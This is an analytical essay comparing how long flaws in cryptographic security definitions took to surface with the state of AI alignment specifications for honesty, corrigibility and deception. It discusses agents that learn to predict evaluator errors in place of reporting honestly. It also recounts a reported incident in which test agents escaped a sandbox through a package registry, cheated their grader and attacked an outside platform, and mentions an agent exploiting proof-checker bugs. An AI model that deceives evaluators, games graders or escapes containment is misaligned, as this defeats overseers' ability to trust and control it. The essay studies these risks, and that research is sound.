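An honest answer need not be truthful. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on assistants to judge offside. The assistants are right 99% of the time, and when the referee repeats one of their wrong calls, he is honest but not truthful. The same is true of a referee who has perfect assistants but overrules a correct call because he wrongly thinks someone has bribed them.

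The reverse can happen too. Icard and colleagues discuss Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner named Pablo tries to protect his friend Ramon by telling his interrogators that Ramon is in the cemetery. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house, but by coincidence Ramon is in the cemetery, and he dies as a result. Pablo's statement was truthful but dishonest. It also wasn't deception under the 2023 definition, because the interrogators came to believe something true. An agent can therefore be dishonest without deceiving anyone. It can also deceive while giving only honest answers, by choosing which facts to mention, so guaranteeing either honesty or non-deception wouldn't guarantee the other.

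Developers can often check whether an answer is true but rarely whether it is honest, so they might hope to get honesty by rewarding truth. This hope has some basis. Friedl and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, the best guesses of an agent that is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer are always correct, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Even the first referee does best by being honest if he is rewarded for every call that turns out to be right, but the difficulty remains of what an agent does when nobody can check its answers.

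### The weather reporter

Paul Christiano and two colleagues named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. The problem is to train an AI system to report honestly on latent variables, meaning things its developers can't observe directly.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather. The AI and its developers see the same reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so the developers can check its answers about those measurements. They also want to know whether the sun was shining, which the reports don't mention. The AI may be able to work this out better than they can, but they can reward its answers only according to their own best guess.

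Suppose that, on every day used in training, the developers' guess about the sun is correct. An AI could then get a perfect score by saying what it thinks is true or by predicting what the developers will conclude. The two policies differ only on a day when the developers would be wrong:

| | Training days | A hot, dry but overcast day |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' conclusion from the report | Correct | Sunny |
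| Honest AI | Correct | Overcast |
| AI that predicts the developers' conclusion | Correct | Sunny |

Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of AI an evaluation simulator, and they proved two theorems about it. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator, because predicting the mistakes earns more reward than honesty. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect.

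The other theorem covers an evaluator who is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. If the training method doesn't favour any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof relies on the ambiguity in the weather example. The two goals lead to the same behaviour and reward throughout training, so feedback that depends only on behaviour can't distinguish them, even with more training data of the same kind.

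This impossibility differs in kind from the one that affected the 2020 definition of non-resignability for signatures, which no practical scheme could meet. An agent can always be honest in Friedl and colleagues' sense, since it only has to report its best guess. But this kind of training can't give developers certainty that they have produced such an agent.

The theorem doesn't show how likely a dishonest agent is. Real training methods probably favour some agents over others, for example those with simpler goals, and this might make honesty more or less likely. Thorstad replied to a similar argument about shutdown that lessons from training often carry over to new situations, and his reply applies here too. But a developer who relies on it is depending on an observed tendency of training and no longer has a proof.

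Defining honesty and ensuring it are therefore separate problems, and neither is fully solved. Friedl and colleagues' definition compares an agent's answer with the agent's own model of the world. Developers usually can't read that model, so the definition has the same difficulty that Singh found in FIPA's. It also assumes that the agent and its developers think about the world using the same variables. If the agent has no concept for "sunshine", it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

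To ensure honesty, developers would need evidence beyond the agent's answers. Friedl and colleagues don't offer a solution, but they suggest research on feedback based on what happens inside the system, and on testing detection methods with models whose hidden knowledge is already known.

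## How long the flaws took to surface and who found them

The table below lists 21 flaws from cryptography, in order of publication, followed by six from attempts to define corrigibility, honesty and deception. A definition with two separate gaps has two rows, and where one mistake undid several proofs, only the oldest proof appears. An attack counts as practical if it would have worked against software or a standard that people used or were about to use. The table leaves out extensions to new settings, such as attackers who send quantum queries.

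| Definition or proof | Published | Flaw shown | Years | Practical attack | Found by | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for Rabin's squaring scheme | 1979 | 1980 | 1 | None | Rivest | Chosen decryptions |
| Semantic security | 1982 | 1990 | 8 | 1998 | Naor and Yung | Chosen decryptions |
| Semantic security | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | 1998 | Dolev, Dwork and Naor | Altering a message without reading it |
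| Unforgeable signatures | 1984 | 1999 | 15 | 2015 | Blake-Wilson and Menezes | Keys made to fit someone else's signature |
| Benaloh's ballot secrecy | 1987 | 2014 | 27 | 2017 | Bernhard and Smyth | A dishonest ballot box |
| Lunchtime definition | 1990 | 1991 | 1 | 1998 | Rackoff and Simon | Decryptions after the challenge |
| Rackoff and Simon's definition | 1991 | 2001 | 10 | 2001 | Manger | Error messages and timing |
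| Rackoff and Simon's definition | 1991 | 2009 | 18 | None | Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz | Exact wording of the forbidden query |
| Accessible information, for quantum keys | 1996 | 2005 | 9 | None | König, Renner and colleagues | What happens once the key is used |
| TLS proof | 2001 | 2002 | 1 | 2003 | Vaudenay | Padding errors |
| TLS proof | 2001 | 2002 | 1 | 2011 | Dai | Predictable starting values |
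| SSH proof | 2002 | 2008 | 6 | 2008 | Albrecht, Paterson and Watson | The receiver's reaction to a false length |
| WPA2 handshake proof | 2005 | 2017 | 12 | 2017 | Vanhoef | Installing a key twice |
| WS-Security proof | 2006 | 2019 | 13 | 2019 | Tamarin | Signatures that fit several keys |
| Bluetooth pairing proof | 2009 | 2018 | 9 | 2018 | Biham and Neumann | An unchecked coordinate |
| TLS proof with padding | 2011 | 2013 | 2 | 2013 | AlFardan and Paterson | Small timing differences |
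| Ballot secrecy without a simulator | 2013 | 2015 | 2 | None | Bernhard, Cortier and colleagues | Nothing (too strict) |
| Ballot secrecy with a dishonest server | 2014 | 2018 | 4 | None | Cortier and Lallemand | What a server learns by removing ballots |
| Two-message game, for approximate encryption | 2017 | 2020 | 3 | 2020 | Li and Micciancio | Noise in the results |
| Two-message game, for exact encryption | 2020 | 2024 | 4 | 2024 | Cheon, Choe and colleagues | Occasional wrong answers |
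| Non-resignability | 2020 | 2023 | 3 | None | Don, Fehr and colleagues | Nothing (too strict) |
| FIPA's sincerity rule | 2002 | During drafting | 0 | None | Singh | Whether outsiders can check beliefs |
| Utility indifference | 2010 | 2015 | 5 | None | Soares and colleagues | Building machines that ignore shutdown |
| Off-switch theorem | 2016 | 2017 | 1 | None | Carey | Errors in the robot's own reasoning |
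| Off-switch theorem | 2016 | 2024 | 8 | None | Garber and colleagues | Things the robot knows and the human doesn't |
| Deception read off behaviour | 2023 | 2026 | 3 | None | Starace and colleagues | Agents that act the same either way |
| Harms's corrigibility formula | 2024 | 2025 | 1 | None | Harms | Rewards for ruin |

The cryptographic flaws took between one and 27 years to surface, with a median of six. Counting only the first flaw in each definition or proof gives a median of five. The flaw in the signature definition by Goldwasser and colleagues took 15 years to surface, or 11 if counted from the definition's 1988 journal version.

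### Starting the clock at deployment

Eight of the flaws affected systems with a clear launch date, so for these we can also measure the time to discovery from the year people began to use the system.

| Flaw | In use from | Years from publication | Years from deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS padding | 1999 | 1 | 3 |
| TLS starting values | 1999 | 1 | 3 |
| TLS timing, after the first fix | 2006 | 2 | 7 |
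| SSH length field | 2000 | 6 | 8 |
| Bluetooth coordinate | 2007 | 9 | 11 |
| Wi-Fi key installation | 2003 | 12 | 14 |
| Error messages in RSA with OAEP | 1998 | 10 | 3 |
| Dishonest ballot box in Helios | 2008 | 27 | 6 |

Counting from deployment instead of publication changes the median only slightly, from 7.5 years to 6.5, but narrows the range from 1–27 years to 3–14. The first six times get longer because people were using these protocols before anyone published the proofs. The last two get shorter because the definitions were older than the systems. Counting from publication better shows how long experts had to notice a flaw, while counting from deployment better shows how long users were exposed to it.

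Of the 15 flaws that led to a practical attack, seven were public one to 16 years before the attack. Three of those seven led to the same attack, Bleichenbacher's in 1998, on a standard that had no proof. The other eight flaws became public in the same year as the attack.

### Who found them

Other theorists found 12 of the 21 cryptographic flaws, people who attack or build systems found six, and an automated tool found one. In the other two cases, an original author helped find the flaw. Paterson co-wrote both the 2011 proof about TLS and the 2013 attack, and David Bernhard co-wrote both the 2013 ballot definition and the survey that showed it was too strict. This division is rough. Li and Micciancio, for instance, count as theorists here, but they also recovered keys from working software.

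Authors suspected more than these numbers show. Krawczyk warned that his result about TLS was fragile, and the 2015 ballot survey explicitly assumed an honest ballot box. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) wrote in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* that their list of ways to break a signature scheme was not exhaustive. They also believed they had allowed for the most powerful attack open to an enemy who uses the scheme "in a natural manner". They may well have been right and still left the gap, because making a strange key to claim someone else's signature is not a natural use.

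Some authors know about a weakness long before anyone publishes it. The 1995 definition for key distribution included a method for deciding which two parties' sessions belong together. Rogaway writes that he regretted this choice "almost immediately", and he and his co-authors used a different method in a later paper. In 2004 he cited a recent paper that correctly criticised the original choice.

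The six flaws found by attackers and implementers all concern how real software behaves, such as what a server does with a bad message or when a phone installs a key. Theorists more often found harms or attacker abilities that a definition had omitted, sometimes years before anybody could exploit them. Both groups are small, and the same people appear repeatedly. Menezes, who helped find the gap in the signature definition, also found errors in the proof of a key agreement protocol called HMQV. Mridul Nandi has found flaws in the proofs of about a dozen schemes, and Koblitz and Menezes jokingly nominate him for an award as the field's most prolific finder of flawed proofs. How long a flaw takes to surface may therefore depend heavily on what a few people choose to read.

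The one discovery by a tool also needed people, because a tool can check far more cases than a person can, but only against the model it is given. Tamarin found the attack on WS-Security only after Jackson and colleagues had corrected its rule for signatures. Koblitz and Menezes give a later example from TLS 1.3, which lets two computers start from a key they already share. Researchers had analysed this option by hand and with automated tools, but in March 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack that misleads a client about which computer it is communicating with.

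### Which omissions took longest to notice

| What was missing | Years to discovery, flaw by flaw | Median |
|---|---|---|
| An unstated or overlooked assumption | 1, 4, 9, 13, 18, 27 | 11 |
| Composition with another component | 9, 12 | 10.5 |
| A new use | 3, 15 | 9 |
| An ability of the attacker | 1, 1, 4, 8, 9 | 4 |
| A signal the attacker can observe | 1, 2, 6, 10 | 4 |
| Nothing (the definition was too strict) | 2, 3 | 2.5 |

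Flaws in assumptions took longest to surface. This group contains the honest ballot box, the wording of the forbidden query, the belief that a signature fits only one key, Bluetooth's whole points, the fresh starting values in TLS and the error-free answers in exact encryption. Some of these could go in other groups. For example, a dishonest ballot box could count as an ability of the attacker. Moving it would change the two groups' medians to nine and six but leave their order the same. With so few flaws in each group, the medians are only a rough guide.

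A plausible reason for the pattern is that an attacker's abilities are written into the game, so a critic can go through them and ask what else an attacker might do, while an unstated assumption isn't there to be checked. The early definitions for encryption and signatures, for instance, all concern a single user. Koblitz and Menezes point out that if an attacker can try all users at once for about the same effort, the risks add up. If the chance of breaking any one user's key is one in a billion and there are ten million users, the chance of breaking at least one is about one in a hundred.

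For authenticated encryption, which both hides a message and detects tampering, the longest delay came before any definition existed. Practitioners had wanted it for decades, but according to Rogaway nobody published a definition until 2000, mainly because nobody noticed that it needed one. Cryptographers had separate definitions for secrecy and for authentication tags, and assumed that using both tools would achieve both goals, but some ways of combining them don't work. After the first definition was published, revisions came quickly. *Provable security of Internet protocols* (Stebila, 2018) lists at least six papers between 2000 and 2012 with increasingly complex definitions, meant to capture increasingly realistic threats.

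### Shorter times for alignment

The median time to discovery for the six alignment flaws is two years, a third of the median for cryptography. Three surfaced within about a year and a half. The slowest to surface, a flaw concerning what the robot knows and the human doesn't, took eight years.

Most alignment definitions are young, so any flaw that takes 15 years to find is still missing from the record. These short times therefore don't show that anyone is checking alignment definitions more thoroughly. The same effect may exist within cryptography, where the median time is nine years for flaws in definitions and proofs published before 2010, and three years for those published since. Cryptographers may have become faster at finding flaws, or they may not yet have found the ones that take longer to find, and the table doesn't show which.

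A short time to discovery also doesn't measure how many flaws remain. Suppose ten definitions each contain a flaw, and a careful reader examines only two of them, finding both flaws within a year. The recorded times to discovery are then at most one year, but the other eight flaws remain undiscovered. Alignment definitions have few careful readers, as the history of Harms's formula shows.

In cryptography, researchers found some of the flaws that took longer to surface, including the ones in Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, by studying real products. Nobody has deployed a system whose safety rests on one of the corrigibility or deception definitions, so researchers can't find flaws in those definitions this way.

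### What the sample leaves out

The table includes only definitions and proofs in which somebody found a flaw, so it can't show what share of definitions fail, and its median doesn't predict how long a new definition will last. It also omits most of the dozen ballot definitions that the 2015 survey criticised.

Flaws that people catch early may leave no trace in the literature. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), a theorist recalls a colleague who wanted to prove an operating system secure and had written a formula to express this. The theorist showed him on a blackboard that every function satisfies the formula, so proving it would have shown nothing about the system. The colleague said they would have to find another formula. Criminals and intelligence agencies also have good reason to keep quiet about flaws they find, so somebody may have known about some of these flaws before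 the years given in the table.

Koblitz and Menezes list ten important proofs that turned out to contain errors, along with the papers that exposed them. The errors took between two and 11 years to surface, with a median of seven, about the same as for the definitions. That is surprising because a faulty step in a proof ought to be easier to find than an omission from a definition. Koblitz and Menezes think few people check the proofs. Authors and reviewers work to conference deadlines, and the proofs are often in appendices that reviewers aren't expected to read. The field's main preprint site also received 24 papers a week in 2018, up from fewer than four a week in 2002.

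Some definitions have lasted. The definition of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one, dates from about 1982. It requires that no feasible program can tell the output from truly random bits. Rogaway called the definition "deep and useful" in 2004, and cryptographers still rely on it after some 44 years. Semantic security is equally old and still sound for its original purpose, keeping messages secret from someone who only listens. The trace-distance criterion for quantum keys has lasted 21 years.

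Rogaway's account of a similar definition, for ciphers that encrypt one block of data at a time, suggests why such definitions last. The definition lets the attacker request the encryption of any blocks, which is usually more than a real attacker could do, and requires the results to look random. He thinks simple, pessimistic definitions work best for basic components, even if more complicated ones would be more realistic. A voting system or a login protocol must serve many purposes at once, so its designers can more easily overlook something. But a definition's survival is weak evidence that it is sound, since Benaloh's might also have seemed to be holding up for 27 years.

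### The dispute over provable security

Cryptographers disagree about what this history implies for their methods. Koblitz and Menezes list 13 further kinds of protocol whose security proofs had problems because of inadequate definitions, including blind signatures, group key agreement and encryption meant to resist mass surveillance. They describe several other cases in more detail. The usual definition of key agreement, for example, doesn't cover an attacker who steals Alice's secret key and uses it to pose as Bob to Alice. A proof for a password protocol covered only an attacker who poses as Alice to the server. Soon afterwards, another researcher showed that, with some encryption schemes, an attacker could learn Alice's password by posing as a second user.

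The dispute began in 2007, when a paper by Koblitz and Menezes argued that mathematical theorems are often of limited relevance to security. Their *Another look at security definitions* (2013) reported "a surprising amount of uncertainty" about which definitions are right. The journal published it despite very unfavourable reports from both referees, then invited Koblitz and Menezes onto its editorial board. They want cryptographers to stop using the term "provable security" and to make more modest claims to the public, but they don't oppose proofs.

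Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, replied that rigour matters more in cryptography than in any other field. Attackers will do things the designer never expected, so the designer's intuition is a poor guide. Goldreich accepts that people have broken schemes that were proved secure under bad definitions, but he is amazed that anyone blames the proofs instead of the definitions. He argues that mistakes are a reason to apply rigorous analysis more carefully, and that schemes based on intuition fail far more often.

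He gives no figures for that last claim, but the 1988 signature paper offers some support. Goldwasser and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier proposals and found that attackers could forge signatures in some way in ten of them. The exception, from 1983, came with a proof. One of the ten also had a proof, which showed that recovering the secret key was as hard as factoring, but John Pollard found a way to forge a signature on any message without the key. That fits Goldreich's view that what people prove matters most.

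Goldreich also defends artificial counterexamples. He says Koblitz and Menezes take them as a sign that no real problem exists. He points out that attacks with unrestricted access to decryption once seemed contrived and later harmed real systems. Several practical attacks in the table support his point, since they exploited weaknesses that had looked theoretical for years.

Damgård, in *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography*, takes a milder position. He agrees that a proof holds only in a particular model and that designers can't foresee every attack or every use. But he argues that designers should aim for a proof from the start, because the extra step needed to make the proof work may stop an attack nobody has thought of. He says a proof tying the old PKCS #1 standard to the difficulty of RSA would have ruled out Bleichenbacher's attack. That is true only if the proof allows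 for an attacker who can send messages to the server, since Rabin's proof tied his scheme to factoring and still didn't prevent Rivest's attack.

Designing for a proof can also remove protection. HMQV modified an older protocol that checked public keys to stop a known attack. HMQV's designer dropped the check because the new proof didn't seem to need it, and this left some versions of HMQV vulnerable to that attack. Koblitz and Menezes recommend keeping such safety margins even when no theorem requires them.

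Damgård also describes a gap that nobody had closed or exploited when he wrote. An attacker records encrypted messages sent to many computers, then breaks into some of the computers one at a time, choosing each target based on what the earlier ones revealed. The natural proof that the attacker learns only the messages sent to those computers fails, although the claim seems obvious. The standard definitions consider a single key that stays secret, whereas here there are many keys and the attacker obtains some of them. A special kind of encryption solves the problem but requires extra messages between sender and receiver. Damgård thinks it is reasonable for practitioners to use ordinary encryption anyway, provided they know the risk.

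More recently, some cryptographers have said the field is mature enough that researchers routinely find and correct such flaws. The record supports the claim about correction, since researchers proposed repairs for most of the flaws in the table, often in the same paper that revealed them. It is harder to judge whether they now find flaws routinely, because nobody knows how many remain. Koblitz and Menezes, writing between 2019 and 2021, saw no notable improvement in quality control since the early 2000s.

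The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Goldreich and Damgård also dislike the term "provable security", and all of them accept that a correct proof can rest on an inadequate definition. They differ mainly over the remedy. Goldreich wants better definitions, while Koblitz and Menezes also want more old-fashioned attempts to break things. The table partly supports both views, since theorists found most of the flaws but people working on real systems found the ones in Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and SSH.

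## How far the record carries over to alignment specifications

AI safety researchers have drawn lessons from cryptography since at least 2013, before most of the alignment definitions in the table existed. They agree that a proof can't show that its own definition is the right one, but disagree about how much this matters for AI and whether cryptography is a good guide.

### Two doubts that a proof leaves

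In a 2013 post for MIRI, which he then ran, Luke Muehlhauser argued that a security proof still leaves doubt about whether the system's formal requirements are the right ones and whether the proof is correct. His example of an incorrect proof comes from a 2007 signature scheme, which another team broke two years later. The error was in a four-page proof. The same doubts apply to a proof that an AI is "friendly", MIRI's word at the time for an AI that acts in humanity's interests. Muehlhauser thought the doubt about requirements would be much worse for AI, because specifying friendliness involves a lot of philosophy and people are bad at philosophy.

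Muehlhauser still wanted proofs, because he thought an AI with a proof might work and one without would certainly fail. Cryptography supports the first claim better than the second, since people still use RSA although nobody has proved that breaking it requires factoring. He also suggested that developers might need to verify only the top layer of an AI, which controls the rest. That would leave less to specify, and it resembles Carey's later proposal for a small, verified shutdown module.

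### Dai and Christiano

Wei Dai, who had described the predictable starting values in SSH, drew a more pessimistic conclusion. In a comment addressed to Paul Christiano, he pointed out that cryptographers took decades to turn the idea of security into precise definitions and find schemes that met them. The earliest public-key schemes in use were all broken during that time. Dai expected alignment to take longer, because its concepts are harder to define and its experiments harder to run. He thought that having only roughly the right idea when powerful AI arrives could be worse than having none, because it might make people feel safe enough to go ahead.

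"Decades" is about right. Twenty years passed between RSA in 1978 and Cramer and Shoup's practical scheme in 1998.

Christiano has compared his own method to early cryptography. He proposes a way to train an AI, then tries to tell a concrete story in which the trained AI deceives its developers and resists correction. If he can, he changes the training method and tries again, until no plausible story is left. In his account, cryptographers also began by telling stories, about how someone might learn a secret, and these only gradually turned into definitions such as semantic security.

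Dai asked why the comparison didn't make Christiano more pessimistic. Christiano answered that people don't expect a security proof to rule out every attack. He guessed that for almost any practical system with a proof, an outsider with a theoretical background, such as himself, could quickly describe attacks that the proof doesn't cover. He suggested SSH as a test and, after skimming a paper that analysed it, guessed that its authors already knew of such attacks. He also doubted that analysing an AI's alignment is much like analysing a system's security.

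The record partly supports him, since the early TLS and SSH papers acknowledged some of their proofs' limits. But a reader can list several of a proof's omissions and miss the one that matters. Someone who read the Wi-Fi proof in 2005 could have noticed that it left out stolen passwords, power measurements and faulty random numbers, and still not have thought of installing a key twice.

Christiano and Dai also disagreed about when to write definitions. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Dai found this too vague, because an AI can misunderstand what people want, and it isn't clear how bad the misunderstanding must be before the AI no longer counts as trying. He suggested a formal version, in which an AI is X% aligned if, with unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible.

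Christiano objected that this tests how well an AI design solves an unrealistic problem. A design that runs very accurate simulations of human brains at enormous speed might score well but has little in common with promising approaches to alignment. The definition also doesn't cover an AI with ordinary computing power, whose imperfect understanding of people is a large part of the difficulty. Christiano had no formal alternative. He thought precise definitions were useful but less urgent than progress on the problem, and would be easier to write afterwards. Dai replied that other people can't easily help with a problem without knowing what its central term means.

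The history of authenticated encryption supports Dai on this point, because some of the methods people used during the long wait for a definition didn't work.

### Can anyone refute a definition of honesty?

Dai's essay *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025) gives another reason for pessimism. As an intern in the cryptography group of a large software company, Dai had to try to break a random-number generator that someone in another department had invented. He had no experience with this kind of attack but soon found one, and the inventor switched to an established algorithm. Cryptographers have so many experiences like this that they learn to distrust their own designs.

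Philosophical ideas seldom fail so clearly. A critic can show that an idea has a strange consequence, but its defender can accept the consequence. Philosophers also have no well-tested standard philosophy to fall back on, whereas cryptographers have established ciphers. One reader asked what was left of the analogy without these two features. Dai answered that people in both fields are prone to overconfidence, and that many philosophers show it by confidently holding positions that conflict with one another's.

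Formal definitions of corrigibility have been refuted more clearly than Dai's argument would suggest. The counterexamples involving heavy machinery (Soares and colleagues), a sign error (Carey) and a flooded town (Harms) all use numbers that anyone can check, and Harms accepted the result and withdrew his formula. These refutations were possible because the definitions were formal enough to calculate with and everyone agreed that the outcomes were bad.

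That agreement is missing for some questions about honesty and deception. Philosophers disagree about whether letting someone keep a false belief is deception, so a definition that gives either answer will have defenders. But cryptographers have had similar disputes, for example over whether an attack on homomorphic encryption relied on misuse of the scheme. The difference Dai describes between the fields is therefore one of degree, and writing a definition formally makes that difference smaller.

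### The case for guaranteed safety

Other researchers want AI safety to rely much more on formal specifications. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that mathematical proof is the only way to control AI systems much more capable than people. In 2024 David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, described a general approach with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's behaviour meets the specification in the model.

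The approach is attractive because people wouldn't have to trust or understand the AI. It could produce a design together with a proof that the design is safe, and a small, trusted program could check the proof. Checking a proof takes little computation, though finding one may be very hard.

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains why testing can't do the same job. One input that makes a program do something forbidden is enough to show that the program is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires covering every input and every number of steps. A cleverer AI tester finds more flaws but doesn't remove this difference. Kang and Kim prove that for any testing program that eventually stops searching, there are infinitely many unsafe programs in which it finds nothing wrong.

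A proof can cover every case by using an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start, still holds after every step and rules out the harm. Suppose a program pumps water into an empty 100-litre tank one litre at a time, and adds a litre only if the tank holds fewer than 99. The invariant is that the tank holds no more than 99 litres. This is true when the tank is empty, and no step can make it false, so the program can never make the tank overflow. The proof covers only the water that the program adds, so it doesn't rule out an overflow caused by rain.

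Andrew Dickson's objections, published in 2024, are mostly about applying proofs to the physical world. A proof concerns symbols, and a guarantee about the physical world would also need a detailed model of everything relevant and accurate measurements of its current state. Nobody has either for the threats that people worry about most, which involve human bodies and societies. In the discussion that followed, another reader raised the further problems of defining which arrangements of matter count as safe and predicting what a large neural network will do.

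Omohundro replied that he had the narrower aim of protecting the world's infrastructure from AI attacks. This would take software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, hardware that doesn't leak signals and social institutions that resist manipulation. A typical requirement would be that a device never reveals its secret key. Protected hardware could then limit how much computing power an AI gets and whether it can copy itself. People can already verify systems this way but rarely do, because it takes so much work. Omohundro expected AI to make it fast and easy.

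The reader agreed that this would help but thought it could be only part of a solution, since a powerful AI might build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro accepted that this could be a huge problem. His plan for lasting safety requires every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before that infrastructure existed would be the most dangerous.

Omohundro's reply makes the specification problem easier, because "never reveals its key" is far clearer than "friendly". But his list includes some of the items that cryptographers have found hardest. Koblitz and Menezes think no formal model can cover the signals that hardware leaks. And proving that an institution resists manipulation requires first defining manipulation, which is also one of the main difficulties in defining corrigibility.

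### Where the risk goes

Kang and Kim are in favour of proofs, but they list four things that a safety proof takes for granted:

- The program that checks the proof accepts only valid proofs.
- The mathematical theory behind it is consistent.
- The formal definition of safety means what people intend.
- The deployed system can't do anything that the system in the model can't.

Their example of the last is an escape in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents could download software packages through a registry, the only component with limited internet access. OpenAI had tested the environment on the assumption that the registry only fetched packages, but the agents found that they could also make it send requests elsewhere. They got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.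 Kang and Kim point out that a proof about the environment as OpenAI understood it could have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

Lindell's proof about Bluetooth pairing failed in the same way. People took nine years to find that mismatch, but in the July 2026 case the systems under test found the mismatch themselves.

### Does the system look for gaps?

A capable AI that gains by getting around its specification may search it for gaps, as Soares and colleagues warned, whereas an encryption scheme never searches its own security definition for gaps.

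Christiano thinks developers should be able to avoid building such an AI. If code he wrote began looking for ingenious ways to kill him, he would conclude that he had made an avoidable design mistake, much as with badly insecure software. The training process is also not itself an adversary. Developers have an advantage over cryptographers because they choose which AI to build, while a cryptographer has to allow for every possible attacker.

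But developers want a specification partly to find out whether they have made that mistake, so they can't assume they haven't. The July incident also shows that current systems can search for gaps very well. According to Kang and Kim, most of the agents had already completed their task by cheating, and their first target was the program that graded them. The incident suggests that once a system has a motive to look for gaps, a flaw in its specification will be found sooner than the flaws in cryptography were. It doesn't show how AI systems behave in ordinary use, because OpenAI had set the agents to work on hacking.

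### Can people see the failure and repair it?

The designers of the Let's Encrypt draft blocked the attack soon after Andrew Ayer reported the flaw, and people updated their phones and laptops after the Wi-Fi attack. Some cryptographic failures are harder to manage, because an eavesdropper leaves no trace and nobody can take back a message that has already been read. But a misaligned AI might also resist being replaced, which a broken cipher can't do.

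A failed definition of corrigibility could produce an AI that resists correction. A failed definition of honesty could also go unnoticed, because developers rely on the AI's answers to find out what is wrong. Friedl and colleagues' weather example shows how this could happen. This difference from cryptography is a reason to trust alignment specifications less, but how much less depends on how capable the AI is. If it can't stop developers from withdrawing or retraining it, they can still learn from mistakes as cryptographers have.

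### Who checks?

Cryptography has thousands of researchers, public competitions for new standards, and people who make their reputations by breaking schemes. Even so, Koblitz and Menezes think too few people read the proofs. Alignment has far fewer readers. Christiano was already one of the best-known alignment researchers when Dai told him it was strange how few people had commented on his ideas online. With so few readers, even definitions that nobody has criticised are likely to contain flaws.

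Unlike the other differences between the fields, this one could change quickly. Money would help, and so might AI systems that read proofs.

### Is the target clear?

Most people can tell whether a message is secret. It is harder to tell whether a ballot is secret, as the long series of definitions of ballot secrecy shows, and harder still to tell whether an AI system is honest or corrigible. Researchers disagree about whether corrigibility is a single concept, and Dai and Christiano couldn't agree on what "aligned" means.

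The clarity of the target varies within each field as well as between them. "The off switch still works" is about as clear as anything in cryptography, while "the agent doesn't manipulate people" is less clear. A specification deserves more trust if it covers something narrow, such as a key, a switch or a limit on computing power. But people may treat a proof about something narrow as if it covered the broad concept, as the designers of the ACME draft did with unforgeability.

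### A test or a goal?

Cryptographers use a definition to judge a scheme that somebody has designed, whereas alignment researchers often want the AI to maximise the definition, as with Harms's formula. A small error in the definition matters much more when an AI is maximising it.

Suppose a specification scores almost every plan correctly, but 1 plan in 10,000 is harmful and still gets the highest possible score. If engineers draw up a plan without consulting the specification and then use it to check the plan, the chance that the plan is one of these harmful ones is 0.01%. If an AI instead generates 100,000 plans at random and picks the one with the highest score, about ten of the 100,000 will be harmful plans with the highest possible score, and the chance that there is at least one is more than 99.99%.

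The record from cryptography is probably too encouraging about specifications that an AI maximises. It is a better guide to specifications that people use as tests. But a test becomes a goal if an AI keeps submitting designs until one passes. That could happen under the plan in which an untrusted AI supplies designs with proofs, because the AI would search for any design that meets the specification, including ones that do so only because of a gap in the specification.

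### What AI changes

Omohundro's prediction that AI would make proofs easy to produce has held up well. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written after receiving about 4,000 problems. Many came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Machine checking removes most doubt about whether a proof is correct. In a 2005 message that Muehlhauser quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained that if the underlying theory is consistent, a checked proof of 10,000 steps is as reliable as one of ten steps. Machine checking would probably have caught many of the errors that Koblitz and Menezes found in ten important proofs. It would also have exposed the faulty argument that a signature scheme could meet the 2020 definition of non-resignability, because no correct proof existed.

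The proof checker can also have bugs. Kang and Kim report that Lean's developers fixed one that people had found with the help of an OpenAI model, and then three more that AI testing had found. An OpenAI agent used one of the three to produce two separate "proofs" of a false statement. Using a second, independent checker or keeping the checker small enough to read can reduce this risk. Fixing these bugs made proofs more trustworthy but didn't improve anyone's definitions.

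Definitions are harder to check than proofs because they can only be checked against what people want. Kang and Kim make this point about mathematics too. Lean can confirm that a statement is a theorem, but someone has to read the definitions to see whether it is the theorem the mathematician meant.

AI systems could still help by looking for examples that a definition handles badly. A computer can confirm that Harms's formula gives ruin a higher score than obedience in the park-and-library example. Someone then has to recognise that flooding the town is a bad outcome, which is easy in this case but would be much harder for subtle manipulation. AI could also make the problem worse. If proofs become easy to produce, many more systems will come with one, and there may be no more people than before to read the definitions.

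### Margins, comparisons and review

When cryptographers propose remedies for bad definitions, they mostly assume that some flaws will remain. Koblitz and Menezes, for example, advise keeping protections that the proof doesn't require. For an AI proved corrigible, this would mean keeping monitoring, restricted permissions and an off switch that the AI can't reach. A designer can also build a safety margin into the definition by assuming an attacker more powerful than any real one is likely to be, as the standard definition for block ciphers does.

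Another remedy is to compare several definitions. Dai suggests handling philosophical uncertainty in a similar way, by showing that an alignment method would turn out acceptably under every plausible view of what values are. He argues that an AI that only follows human values is aimed at the wrong target if there are objective moral truths, while an AI built to find and obey such truths could be disastrous if there are none. A method that is acceptable in both cases doesn't require anyone to settle the question first.

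Comparing definitions helps most when they come from people with different concerns, as when Rackoff and Simon's definition turned out to be equivalent to non-malleability. It helps less when the definitions share an assumption. For example, definitions of ballot secrecy long assumed that the ballot box was honest.

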